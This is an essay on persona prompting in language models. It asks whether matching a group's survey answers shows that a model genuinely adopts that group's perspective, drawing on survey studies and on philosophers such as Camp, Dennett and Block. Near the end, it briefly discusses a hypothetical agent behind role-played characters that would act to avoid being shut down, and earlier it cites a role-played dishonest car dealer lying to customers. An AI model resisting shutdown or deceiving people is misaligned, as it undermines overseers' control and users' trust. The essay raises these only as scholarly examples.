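# Whether persona fidelity shows that a language model genuinely adopts a perspective

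## Persona prompts, group surveys and the question a match leaves open

A persona prompt tells a language model to answer as a particular person or as a member of a particular group, such as a strong Democrat, a Catholic or a retired woman in Florida. Persona fidelity is how closely the model's answers match those of the real people described. Pollsters, market researchers and AI developers all have uses for it. On some survey questions current models come very close, but researchers disagree about what that shows. A model might match a group because it represents what motivates the group's members, or because it has absorbed a widely shared picture of them.

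A poll about Donald Trump shows how the method works. In June 2025, the survey company Verasight asked 1,500 American adults whether they approved of how he was handling his job as president. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) then put the same question to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, once for every respondent. Each prompt told the model to stand in for a human respondent and gave it a persona based on that respondent's real traits. One sample persona is a 61-year-old white woman in Florida with a bachelor's degree and an income of $50,000 to $75,000, politically moderate and independent. The prompt then gave the question and five options, from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove" plus "don't know". The model had to return one of them word for word.

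| | Model | Real respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All adults, approve | 39% | 42% |
| All adults, disapprove | 60% | 55% |
| All adults, don't know | 0% | 3% |
| Young people, disapprove | 76% | 68% |
| Black respondents, disapprove | 85% | 70% |

The model's estimate for the public as a whole was within a few points. For Black respondents, its estimate leaned in the right direction but was 15 points too extreme. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in the result. The overall error on this question has since shrunk. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, used a more elaborate procedure with the newer GPT-5.4 and missed Trump's approval figures by 2.1 points on average, roughly the difference expected between two real polls of 1,000 people.

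### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. At a temperature setting of zero, the program picks the most probable token, and at one it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A persona prompt changes the text that those probabilities depend on. For example, adding "strong Democrat" to the prompt makes "strongly disapprove" a more likely continuation.

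Developers first train a model only to continue text, which produces a base model. They then usually train it further, on example conversations and with rewards for preferred answers, until it follows instructions and behaves as an assistant. Nearly every model the public uses is post-trained in this way. Researchers can ask a post-trained model to play a respondent, but for a base model they have to write a document that breaks off where the answer belongs. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, did this with a mock database of survey records. It contained two complete records on harmless matters (weather forecasts, commuting), followed by the target person's record, which stopped at an open bracket.

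Post-training also changes how widely a model's answers spread. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions on survey and experiment data from 20 sources. Post-training helped a lot on questions where people mostly agree. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, vanished at about 0.8 on a scale from 0 (unanimity) to 1 (an even split across the options), and became a loss beyond that. Their explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for leaving some probability on everything people write, while preference training pushes the probability toward one well-rated answer. The loss may be partly reversible. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), further fine-tuning restored much of a model's lost ability to take on perspectives given in its prompt, and left its default behaviour mostly unchanged.

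### Collecting the answers

Many personas list only demographic facts. A longer one, from *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), describes a white college-educated man in his thirties who is a strong Democrat, rarely follows politics, forms his opinions issue by issue, and is somewhat more conservative on climate than others who share his politics. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) builds each profile from a person's answers to other survey questions. A digital twin is a persona based on an archive about one real person, such as interviews and past answers.

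Whatever the persona, researchers usually want a response distribution, which is the share of a group's or a model's answers that falls on each option. They have three common ways to get one from a model.

One method is to simulate a single persona per call, as Morris did with the Trump question. The model answers once as that respondent, and the researcher counts the answers across calls. This procedure looks most like a survey, and it needs one call per simulated person, or more if each persona answers several times.

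**Option probabilities.** The researcher labels the options A, B, C and so on, and reads the probability the model gives to each letter as the next token, without sampling any answers. To simulate a whole country, researchers can average over many personas. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) simulates Moldova by turning sampled Moldovan respondents to the World Values Survey into personas, reading the probabilities for each, and taking the mean. The approach suits base models, but Hu and colleagues found that with post-trained models it was consistently worse than asking for percentages, and in many cases worse than guessing that every option is equally popular. Some companies also withhold the probabilities. Rennard and Xypolopoulos could not get them for GPT-5.5 or through Anthropic's interface.

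Some studies ask the model for the whole distribution of a group's answers. Hu and colleagues told the model that it was a group of individuals with certain shared characteristics and asked what percentage of "your group" would choose each option. Rennard and Xypolopoulos told the model to act as an expert demographic researcher and divide 1,000 hypothetical respondents among the options.

A model may describe the distribution of a group's answers well and still fail to reproduce it when generating answers one after another. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) called this the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, up to Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, on both tasks. Most general-purpose models were still more accurate when they stated the distribution, while models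 specially trained on behavioural data tended to be more accurate when they generated individual answers. One of these specially trained models, Centaur-70B, ranked second on generated answers and last on stated distributions.

This result is slightly awkward for anyone interested in perspectives, because most models look best under the procedure that least resembles answering as somebody. An expert can correctly estimate how Catholics would vote without taking up a Catholic point of view.

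### Measuring the distance on one question

Rennard and Xypolopoulos give the example of a survey question about how much people worry about paying their bills. It comes from the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's standing panel of US adults.

| | A lot | A little | Not at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US public | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Earning $100,000 or more | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
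| Difference | −0.22 | +0.03 | +0.19 |
| Running total of the difference | −0.22 | −0.19 | 0 |

The total variation distance is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for one distribution to equal the other. To get it, add up the differences without their signs and halve the sum:

½ × (0.22 + 0.03 + 0.19) = 0.22

The halving is needed because each changed answer is counted twice, once at the option it leaves and once at the option it joins. So 22 in every 100 high earners would have to answer differently for the group's answers to match the public's.

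The Wasserstein distance also counts how far along the scale the answers would have to move. For options one step apart, add up the running totals without their signs:

0.22 + 0.19 = 0.41 scale steps

Counting how far people would have to move gives the same figure. For the public's answers to match those of the high earners, 22 in 100 people must move out of "a lot". Three of them move one step, to "a little", and 19 move two steps, to "not at all", so the total is 0.03 × 1 + 0.19 × 2 = 0.41.

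Suppose one simulation of the high earners wrongly moves 20 in 100 respondents from "not at all" to "a little", and another wrongly moves 20 in 100 from "not at all" to "a lot". The second simulation is clearly worse, but both have a total variation distance of 0.20 from the real group. The Wasserstein distance is 0.20 for the first and 0.40 for the second.

Huang and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance because it reflects both the average and the shape of a distribution. But it requires ordered answer options, which many survey questions lack. Hu and colleagues prefer total variation, partly because it stays finite when a model gives zero probability to an answer that real people choose. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, becomes infinite in that case. The case is realistic, since GPT-4o-mini's personas almost never said "don't know".

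The distance between a model's answers for two groups measures how much the model shifts its answers from one group to the other, not its error for either group. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked GPT-4o-mini about the average American and then about high earners, its two answers were 0.55 apart, two and a half times the real distance of 0.22. On a question about job worries, Hispanic respondents' real answers differed from the public's by 0.23, but the model's answers for the two were identical.

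### Why people want personas to match groups

Survey researchers have the most obvious motive for simulating people. Morris and colleagues estimate that only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans who get a pollster's call or text complete the interview, whereas simulated people always reply. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes larger hopes, such as sampling elites and small minorities who are hard to reach, using questionnaires too long for people to tolerate, and even surveying respondents from the past. The first studies of persona fidelity encouraged such hopes, and established firms have followed. Gallup is testing simulated responses with Simile, a company that Stanford researchers founded (Marlar and Ritter, *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*).

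Product testing uses the same method with different questions. The software company Qualtrics sells ready-made synthetic panels of US consumers, divided by demographic segment. TechTarget's *Qualtrics expands synthetic research marketing, testing tech* lists Google, Dollar Shave Club and Navy Federal Credit Union among the firms that have tried Qualtrics' tools. For its *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, Verasight asked personas about their weekly coffee budget and their favourite among several invented autumn drinks, and compared their answers with those of real customers.

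AI developers have a different aim, which is to serve people who disagree about values. A model with one fixed outlook will serve some of them badly. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three alternatives a developer might want. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a given population does. Under steerable pluralism, it faithfully reflects a perspective that a user or developer chooses.

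The key word in that definition is "faithfully", and experimenters have to turn it into something they can score. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses two kinds of task. In one, the model decides whether a given value, such as the right to life, supports or opposes an act such as stealing food to feed orphans. In the other, it names the answer that a demographic group most often gives. The second kind requires only the most common answer, so a model can do well without any information about why that answer is common or what the rest of the group thinks.

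Other writers ask for more than matching answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's output can change with the persona without representing the intended perspective faithfully. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which deals with the decision policies of organisations, defines faithfulness as adopting the target policy rather than merely mimicking its outputs. The paper tests this by checking how much weight the model gives to each piece of information in a case. In one domain, models that weighed the information very differently reached similar accuracy. Although this result concerns organisations, models simulating demographic groups can probably also reach the same answers through different processes.

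### Two explanations of a match

If a persona's answers match the group's, one explanation is that the language model has a model of reasons, a representation of which considerations move the group's members and how these combine. For high earners and their bills, the considerations would include savings, debts, job security and the local cost of living. Such a representation would allow for the 12 percent who worry a lot, and it would let the language model answer questions the group has not yet been asked, such as how they would cope with six months out of work.

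The rival explanation is that the model retrieves a stereotype, a widely shared picture of the group that may be partly accurate but ignores differences within it. "Rich people don't worry about bills" is enough to move the answers in the right direction. It would also tend to move them too far, as happened with GPT-4o-mini. The overshoot alone doesn't show which explanation is right, since a language model that represents people's reasons could give income too much weight. Some errors instead understate the differences between groups. In the 2026 study by Morris and colleagues, simulated Democrats were not left-leaning enough and simulated Republicans not right-leaning enough.

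The model may also be retrieving answers more crudely, from published survey tables it has memorised. Rennard and Xypolopoulos argue that this isn't the main explanation, because the models' errors, even for single groups, are about two to four times what sampling noise would produce, and copying from a table would be more accurate. The models could still be drawing on a general picture of the group, which doesn't require memorised tables.

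Both explanations can be true of one model, and even of one answer. A model might reason well about money but rely on a stereotype for religion. Within one answer, it might start from a stereotype and adjust it when the persona supplies details, roughly as people do with strangers. Stereotypes also include reasons, such as the gun owner's belief that he needs a gun for self-defence. So a plausible justification given with an answer doesn't show which process produced the answer.

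On a familiar question about a much-studied group, a language model may match people's answers whether or not it represents their reasons. Morris and colleagues report that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95 percent of the variation in presidential approval. A model with no information about Americans except what each party thinks of Trump would do well on that question, so a good score is weak evidence that a model represents people's reasons.

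The explanations predict different results on new questions. Morris also asked about a proposal to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes, an issue that doesn't follow party lines neatly and that had become prominent after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. Among real respondents, 28 percent were for limiting the rules, 43 percent were for keeping them and 29 percent were unsure. Among the model's personas, 59 percent were for limiting the rules, 41 percent were for keeping them and none were unsure. The total variation distance is 0.31. Even with the unsure respondents left out, most personas favour limiting the rules while most real respondents favour keeping them. The question explained the proposal and its main trade-off, so a model that represented homeowners' and renters' reasons would have had relevant information to use.

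Newer models have not closed this gap. The GPT-5.4 procedure that came within about two points on Trump approval missed by 11.0 points on the federal budget and by 12.8 on whether people had heard of recent events in Venezuela. The Venezuela miss is poor evidence of stereotyping, because the events happened after the model was trained and understanding people's reasons would not reveal what had been in the news. The budget miss is harder to explain this way.

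Success on new questions also has more than one possible explanation. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained models to match human response distributions and found that the match carried over to unseen questions in the same domain, while transfer to other topics depended on how closely the topics were related. A model that represents people's reasons would generalize this way, but so would one that relies on party stereotypes, if the new questions divide people along the same party lines as the old ones. Questions on which a group's stereotype predicts the wrong answer, or no answer, would better distinguish the two explanations.

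Nobody can check how accurately a model simulates poorly documented groups. A single wave of a large US panel contains about thirty Black Republicans, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos point out, while a model could simulate a thousand within hours. Hullman and colleagues describe and criticise the usual practice, which is to validate a model where human data exist and then trust it on related cases where they don't. This has some justification if the model represents reasons, because reasons that hold for Black voters and for Republicans may help it simulate people who are both. But if it retrieves stereotypes, it has two that contradict each other and very little text about the people who fit both, and its answers will still look as confident as they did on Trump.

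## Deciding what "adopting a perspective" is to mean

People who say that a language model adopts a perspective could mean at least five things. Suppose the perspective is that of renters in an expensive city.

The prediction claim is that a model can predict how a group will answer, and so match its answers, much as a pollster can forecast how renters will vote on a rent cap. The best evidence is a comparison of the model's response distribution with the group's on questions whose results had not been published when the model was trained. Accurate prediction doesn't require knowing the group's reasons, since a pollster may forecast the vote from old election returns with no idea why renters vote as they do.

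The reasons claim is that the language model has a model of renters' reasons. A biographer who has never rented can work out why one renter voted against a rent cap that would have saved her money. Perhaps she hoped to move soon and feared that capped flats would never come free. Researchers can test the claim by changing one consideration and checking whether the language model's answers shift as real renters' answers do. If the renter no longer plans to move, her objection to the cap should weaken, but her view on who pays for repairs should not change.

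According to the trying-on claim, the model temporarily attends to and evaluates things as renters do, without endorsing the result. An actor playing a renter does something similar when he walks into a flat on stage and looks at the damp on the ceiling before the view. The relevant evidence is what the model picks out and connects when nobody has asked for its opinion.

The endorsement claim is that the model holds the group's values as its own, as a convert does. For example, a landlord who has converted to the tenants' view still supports the rent cap when it costs him money. Evidence for the claim would be that the values guide the model's behaviour both without a persona prompt and when other instructions conflict with them.

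The last example is a member, a tenant who has spent years comparing leases and bills with her neighbours and now understands how the building's rules affect them all. The standpoint claim is that the model has this kind of critical understanding, which a group achieves from its shared situation. Renting a flat does not by itself give a tenant that understanding, so evidence for the claim would have to cover how the model's understanding came about as well as its content.

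Each claim attributes more to the model than the one before, but meeting a more demanding claim doesn't guarantee meeting the others. For example, a renter who has converted to a view may be very bad at predicting how other renters vote.

### What trying on a perspective involves

The most influential account of perspectives comes from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2019), in *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding*. She starts with characterizations, which are intuitive ways of thinking about one subject that combine facts, images and feelings. A feature of a characterization is prominent if the thinker notices and recalls it quickly, and central if it explains many of the other features. A rough measure of centrality is how much of the person's thinking about the subject would have to change if they dropped the feature. In her example, Donald Trump's hair can be very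 prominent in someone's thinking about him without explaining anything.

For Camp, a perspective is an open-ended disposition to form characterizations of any number of subjects and to update them as information comes in. It is a tool for thinking and has no content of its own, so believing or imagining a list of propositions doesn't amount to trying one on. A student can accept that a Feynman diagram is the right way to picture a particle interaction, yet find that it doesn't help her think intuitively. Someone has tried on a perspective only when their own patterns of attention, explanation and response have changed, at least temporarily.

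Camp counts stereotypes as the most familiar kind of characterization. A stereotype of renters is a way of thinking about renters, whereas the renters' perspective is a way of thinking about everything else, such as landlords, the city council or a new tram line. The worry about personas is that a prompt might call up the stereotype without the perspective. The persona would then talk fluently about being a renter but discuss the tram line exactly as the default assistant does.

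If a prompt does get a model to try on the renters' perspective, Camp's account predicts changes well beyond its stated opinions:

- **Salience:** Asked to summarise a long council report, the model should mention the paragraph on evictions earlier, or mention it where it otherwise would not.
- **Emphasis:** It should use rents to explain other things in the report, such as falling school enrolment. If a researcher deletes the rent figures, much of the summary should change.
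- **Unprompted associations:** A question about the tram line should bring up rent rises along the route, though nobody mentioned housing.

A model that had only added the proposition "renters fear eviction" would repeat it on request but summarise the report as before. A changed summary would still not prove that the model had adopted a renter's perspective, because a model with a crude picture of renters as people who relate everything to rent would also change its summary, probably too much. Researchers would need to give real renters the same report and see what they pick out.

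People who share a perspective can also give different answers to the same question. Camp cites a Pew survey in which 51 percent of evangelical Christians said that religions other than Christianity can lead to eternal life, and another in which 95 percent of evangelical leaders called such beliefs incompatible with being a good evangelical. She still counts the dissenting evangelicals as sharing the perspective, because they notice, care about and explain many things in the same ways as orthodox ones. A persona that relied on official doctrine would give the wrong answer for about half of evangelicals on this question.

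In *What's in a perspective?*, Ege Yumuşak (2024) objects that Camp's account cannot be used to distinguish some people with opposing perspectives. Her example is Jen, an actress who joins a feminist discussion group and comes to pay attention to how other women are treated at work, classify unwelcome sexual attention as harassment, and see fear as a fitting response to it. A serial harasser could share these dispositions, since he also has an interest in who is held accountable for what. Yumuşak proposes that a social perspective, such as a feminist one, consists of the questions that structure a person's inquiries.

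The objection seems right at least as a warning about tests. A landlord's lawyer reads the paragraph on evictions as closely as any tenant, so matching a tenant's attention isn't enough to show that a reader has adopted the tenant's perspective. The objection also reveals a limitation of surveys. Because the researcher chooses all the questions, the answers cannot show what the persona would have wanted to know. Researchers could find out by having personas and real renters each write questions for a council official, then comparing the two sets.

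It is also unclear how much of a person one has to take on to adopt their perspective. Adam Smith wrote that to share a father's grief for his only son, he had to imagine being that father, with the father's character, rather than himself in the father's situation. Olivia Bailey (2022), in *Empathy, Sensibility, and the Novelist's Imagination*, develops this idea with the notion of a sensibility, which governs what a person attends to and how it affects them emotionally. A timid person and a thrill-seeker on a rope bridge may both stare at the gaps, but only the thrill-seeker enjoys it. A persona prompt that lists age, income and state of residence describes a person's circumstances but not their sensibility, which the model has to supply.

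Philosophers disagree about whether even people can adopt another person's perspective. Bailey quotes Justin D'Arms, who thinks that someone thick-skinned and quick to laugh may predict a touchy person's irritation at a joke but probably can't simulate it. Amy Kind, in *Bridging the Divide*, finds the usual arguments for such pessimism considerably weaker than they are reputed to be. If D'Arms is right, a person can accurately predict someone's reactions while completely failing to adopt their perspective.

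### Theorising about people or simulating them

A related dispute concerns how people work out what others are thinking. According to theory-theory, they apply generalisations about what people want, believe and do, often without being aware of it. According to simulation theory, they run their own thinking on pretend inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates simulation with a chess player who imagines having her opponent's position and goals, decides on a move, and predicts that her opponent will make it. *The rise of simulation theory* notes that some philosophers, such as Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, hold views that combine the two.

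Neither the form of a prompt nor the output's resemblance to a person's answer shows whether a model is simulating the person or theorising about them. Persona prompting looks like simulation because the researcher supplies the pretended inputs and the model answers in the role. Asking a model to act as a demographer and divide 1,000 respondents among the options looks more like theorising.

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that simulating a mental state requires reusing the mechanism that normally produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her argument with three people and a banana. Lisa sees a yellow banana. A second person visualises one, using the visual system she normally sees with. The third, Rosanna, is a "Super-Reasoner" who generates the same image by reasoning from detailed knowledge of how vision works. Both images resemble Lisa's experience, but Rosanna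 used a theory instead of reusing her visual system. Alvin Goldman replied that reuse isn't sufficient, because someone who visualises the Golden Gate Bridge reuses her visual system without simulating Lisa. A plausible definition of simulation therefore requires both resemblance and reuse.

A language model meets a loose standard of reuse too easily, because the same network computes the renter's answer, the demographer's estimate and a recipe for soup. A stricter standard would require the model to weigh cost and fairness for the renter using the same mechanism as in its ordinary answers, with the renter's circumstances as input. If the prompt instead leads the model to draw on stored information about what renters tend to say, the model is closer to Rosanna. We cannot distinguish these cases from survey answers alone.

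Simulation theory is attractive as an account of how humans understand each other partly because simulation doesn't require them to store much information about how people's minds work. Language models don't need to economize in this way, because they are trained on an enormous amount of text by and about people. So although persona prompting has the form of simulation, it may well work largely by theory, that is, by applying learned information about people, or by a mixture of the two.

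Simulating and theorising would tend to produce different errors. People who simulate others risk projecting their own attitudes onto them, while people who theorise risk applying a generalisation where it doesn't fit. Persona studies contain errors of both types. GPT-4o-mini's overshoot on Black respondents looks like an overextended generalisation. The too-moderate Democrats and Republicans in the newer simulation could come from one default outlook influencing both. Neither pattern is decisive, because a theory can also understate differences and the prompting procedures differed.

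### Whether behaviour could be enough

Survey answers are behaviour, and philosophers have long argued over whether behaviour alone can show that something has a mind. Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, comes close to saying yes. In what he calls the intentional strategy, we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world, and predict that it will act on them. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. He holds that whether the strategy succeeds is an objective fact, even though people choose when to use it.

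By this standard, a persona would have renters' beliefs and desires if we could reliably predict its behaviour in a great many situations by attributing them to it. (Whether the model or the character it plays would then be the believer is a separate question.) Two of Dennett's examples show that the standard is harder to meet than it sounds.

Dennett rejects attributing beliefs to the lectern in his lecture room, even when the attribution predicts its behaviour correctly, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs to fit. For example, if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there, it should stay put, and it does. Similarly, crediting a Republican persona with worries about the border may predict its view of Trump no better than just reading the party label in the prompt.

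Dennett's other example is a thermostat. Its few internal states could be interpreted as beliefs about the room's temperature or, if an engineer attached it to different devices, equally well as beliefs about the water level in a tank. He then imagines giving it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer workable interpretations of its states. A persona that only leans left on ten questions is like the simple thermostat, because the same lean would suit a renter, a teacher or a trade unionist.

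In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that no amount of behaviour is sufficient for intelligence. He rejects the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagines programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say, and store them all in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats the search after each new sentence. The machine would converse as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster".

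The obvious objection is that nobody could build it. Block calculates that if there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them, the number of strings is (10^15)^100 = 10^1500, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a claim about what intelligence is has to hold even for machines that are only logically possible.

Block reports that Dennett suggested an amendment under which sensible responses would show intelligence only if the system produced them without an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. He adds that the amendment is too weak if a system need only postpone the explosion long enough to get through the test, since some version of his machine may then qualify. He thinks it is too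 strong if the system must avoid the explosion altogether, since humans may not meet that requirement.

Later critics question whether the example works. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) argues that no memorizing machine could pass a Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) requires, for the thought experiment, that the table be exhaustive and that its makers not fill it by having sentient beings act out the replies. Under these rules, the paper concludes, nobody could dismiss out of hand the possibility that the program is intelligent.

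Block seems to be right about the concept of intelligence, but his table would be too large to build, which supports Dennett about actual machines. A finite device that handles an open-ended conversation well must be doing something more efficient than looking up whole replies.

That defence of behavioural evidence fails for an ordinary survey. With 100 questions, five options each and 50 groups, a complete table of response distributions has 25,000 entries and fits in a small spreadsheet. A program that drew answers at random from this table would match every group almost perfectly, given enough draws. A slightly larger program that replayed 1,500 stored questionnaires would also reproduce the correlations between answers. The size of language models' errors suggests that they don't work this way, but a good score on a known survey couldn't rule it out.

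Block has two other cases that are closer to what language models might be doing. In one, a man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but the credit belongs to the grandmasters. A persona that recombined what renters have written online would owe its insight to those renters in much the same way. In the other case, a robot uses a stored description of someone's psychological mechanisms to compute what that person would say. Block suspects that the robot simulates the person's thoughts without thinking them, though he admits that his argument is incomplete. Such a robot would satisfy the reasons claim, but whether it would satisfy the trying-on claim remains open.

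### Where a survey falls short of Dennett's standard

Even someone who sides with Dennett should want more than a survey match, because his standard calls for a great many successful predictions and a survey samples only a few dozen responses in one format. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Grokking the intentional stance* asks, in connection with AI risk, why we should expect attributing goals to a system to keep predicting its behaviour in circumstances very different from those observed so far. A persona that answers questions about rent caps as renters do might still advise a friend on a lease, or split a bill with flatmates, in ways no renter would.

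A response distribution also describes a group, whereas the intentional strategy predicts individuals. Suppose 60 percent of renters favour a rent cap and a persona says yes at random in 60 percent of runs. The persona matches the group's distribution perfectly, but there is no set of beliefs and desires from which anyone could predict its answer in a particular run. Most real renters have reasons for their position, and those reasons also affect how they answer other questions. The researcher would have to ask each simulated person many questions and check that one set of attitudes accounts for the answers.

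Surveys also record what Dennett calls opinions, which are roughly bets on the truth of a particular sentence. He thinks most beliefs are more ordinary, such as a person's beliefs about which house he lives in, and that putting a conviction into words often makes it more precise than it was. Choosing a survey option can do this to a vague feeling about zoning. Two people, or a person and a persona, may choose the same option and have little else in common.

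### Endorsement and the tests for each claim

Playing a part doesn't require endorsing it. An actor can play a landlord convincingly without wanting higher rents, and Camp allows people to try on characterizations that they think are wrong. So if a model disowns the renter's values once the persona prompt is gone, the reasons claim and the trying-on claim could still be true of it. Accounts on which language models only ever role-play don't rule out these claims either, since a role-player can still represent reasons.

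Camp distinguishes a borrowed perspective from one's own by degree. The more contexts in which someone shows a perspective's dispositions, the more plausible it is that the perspective is their own, though there isn't always a principled answer as to whether it is. For a model, the relevant contexts would include those in which nobody has assigned it a persona.

| Claim | Human example | Kind of test | What would count against it |
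| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Pollster | Compare response distributions on questions with no published results at the time of training | Errors well above sampling noise |
| Reasons | Biographer | Change one consideration at a time and compare the shifts with real members' | Answers that follow the group label after the reason for them has gone |
| Trying on | Actor | Give open tasks on many subjects and compare what personas and members notice, emphasise and ask | Changes that appear only when the group or its best-known issues come up |
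| Endorsement | Convert | Remove the persona prompt, or add instructions that conflict with the values | Values that disappear with the prompt |
| Standpoint | Long-standing member of a tenants' group | Trace how the understanding arose, and have members assess its content | Mere repetition of conclusions that members had already reached |

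## Deciding what would be doing the adopting: the model or the character it plays

All five claims are about "the model", which can mean either the simulator (the language model that generates the text) or the character (the speaker the text portrays). A single language model can write a tenant's letter of complaint and then the landlord's reply, even though the two want opposite things. So even if the tenant in the letter has a perspective, the language model hasn't necessarily adopted it.

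### The simulator view

In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) compared language models of the GPT-3 generation to the laws of physics. The same physical laws govern the pen of a student who fails an exam and the pen of one who passes, but we attribute each result to the student. By analogy, an opinion in generated text belongs to the character that the prompt produced, and a different prompt would have produced a character with the opposite opinion.

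Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used an imaginary encyclopedia to illustrate a possible reason why training on text produces characters. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small neural network to predict how they continue.

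About a third of the articles the network then wrote were consistent with a type A author, a third with type B, and the rest only with type O. Andreas could identify the author's type with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When he set the network's starting state to the average for type A, it wrote type A statements 89 percent of the time. The network had to infer the author's type to predict an article well. Andreas concludes that a model trained on people who disagree has no beliefs as a whole, and that beliefs exist only for the individual speakers it models. This is a toy example, and real authors' beliefs are much harder to represent than a list of statements.

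A prompt rarely fits only one speaker. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising performer who hasn't settled on a part. They say the model maintains a "superposition" of characters, a probability distribution over the characters that fit the text so far. For example, a renter in Chicago could be a student or a retired bus driver, but the student becomes very unlikely once she mentions her grandchildren.

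Shanahan and colleagues' main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, so it never had a particular object in mind. They note that a chatbot could avoid this by recording the object in a hidden monologue, and current models that reason in writing before they answer can do this.

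If the simulator view is right, a perspective could belong to the character and not to the model, which affects the five claims differently. The endorsement claim is almost trivially true of the character, because a renter described in the prompt as supporting rent caps supports them by definition. It is probably false of the simulator, which would produce an opponent of rent caps just as easily. But the prediction and reasons claims can be true of the simulator, just as a novelist can understand what motivates a character she dislikes.

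### Whether a character has reasons

A character may only appear to have reasons. A detective in a novel explains why he suspects the butler, but the novelist decided that the butler was guilty before writing the chapter. Similarly, a simulated renter may say she opposes a rent cap because she hopes to move, when the model produced "I oppose it" first and then a plausible continuation.

Researchers could adapt the twenty questions game to check whether the renter's answer had a settled reason behind it. They would keep her answer fixed and generate her explanation many times. If she hopes to move in one version and distrusts the council in another, there probably was no settled reason. People also invent explanations for their choices, so the researchers would need to know how stable real renters' explanations are.

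The best evidence for something more than appearance comes from a 2021 experiment by Andreas and two colleagues. Their models read simple laboratory instructions involving beakers of liquid. When the researchers changed a model's internal representation of a full beaker to that of an empty one, the model never wrote an instruction to pour that beaker out. The representation functioned partly as a belief, because it determined which actions made sense. A simulated renter could have reasons in the same sense if the model represented her wish to move and this representation changed her answer about the cap. However, a beaker's contents are much simpler than a person's values, and Andreas says such findings provide only a small part of what a general account would need.

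Shanahan and colleagues think that a model has no literal beliefs or intentions and only role-plays characters. In one of their examples, the model plays a dishonest car dealer with two customers. The first knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the second knows its age but not its mileage. To stay in character, the model has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. A stock phrase about low mileage would fail with the first customer, who already knows the mileage. Playing the role convincingly therefore takes some representation of the dealer's goal and of what each customer knows. The reasons claim requires nothing more, whether or not we call the reasons role-played.

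The physics analogy can also mislead about where the reasons come from. A student's knowledge is in her brain, which is one of the things that physics acts on. But a persona prompt may describe a renter in only fifty words, so nearly everything else she appears to know about leases has to come from the language model. *Simulators* acknowledges that the analogy doesn't carry over directly here. It seems more accurate to say that the character has the commitments and the model supplies the understanding. A test of a persona's reasons is therefore largely a test of the language model, even though the character gives the answers.

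### Whether the simulator view survives post-training

One objection to the simulator view is that there might be an actor behind the characters. The writer Gwern has said that people who use GPT for long enough come to think of it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. *Simulators* replies that we should expect such an agent to try to make text easier to predict and to avoid being shut down, but that nothing in GPT's training encourages this. The model never acts on its own predictions during training, so it isn't rewarded for their consequences.

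This is a good reply for base models. But reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, has the model generate text and rewards it for the results, so the reply's main premise doesn't hold for most models the public uses. Shanahan and colleagues also limit their argument to base models and say that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after further training.

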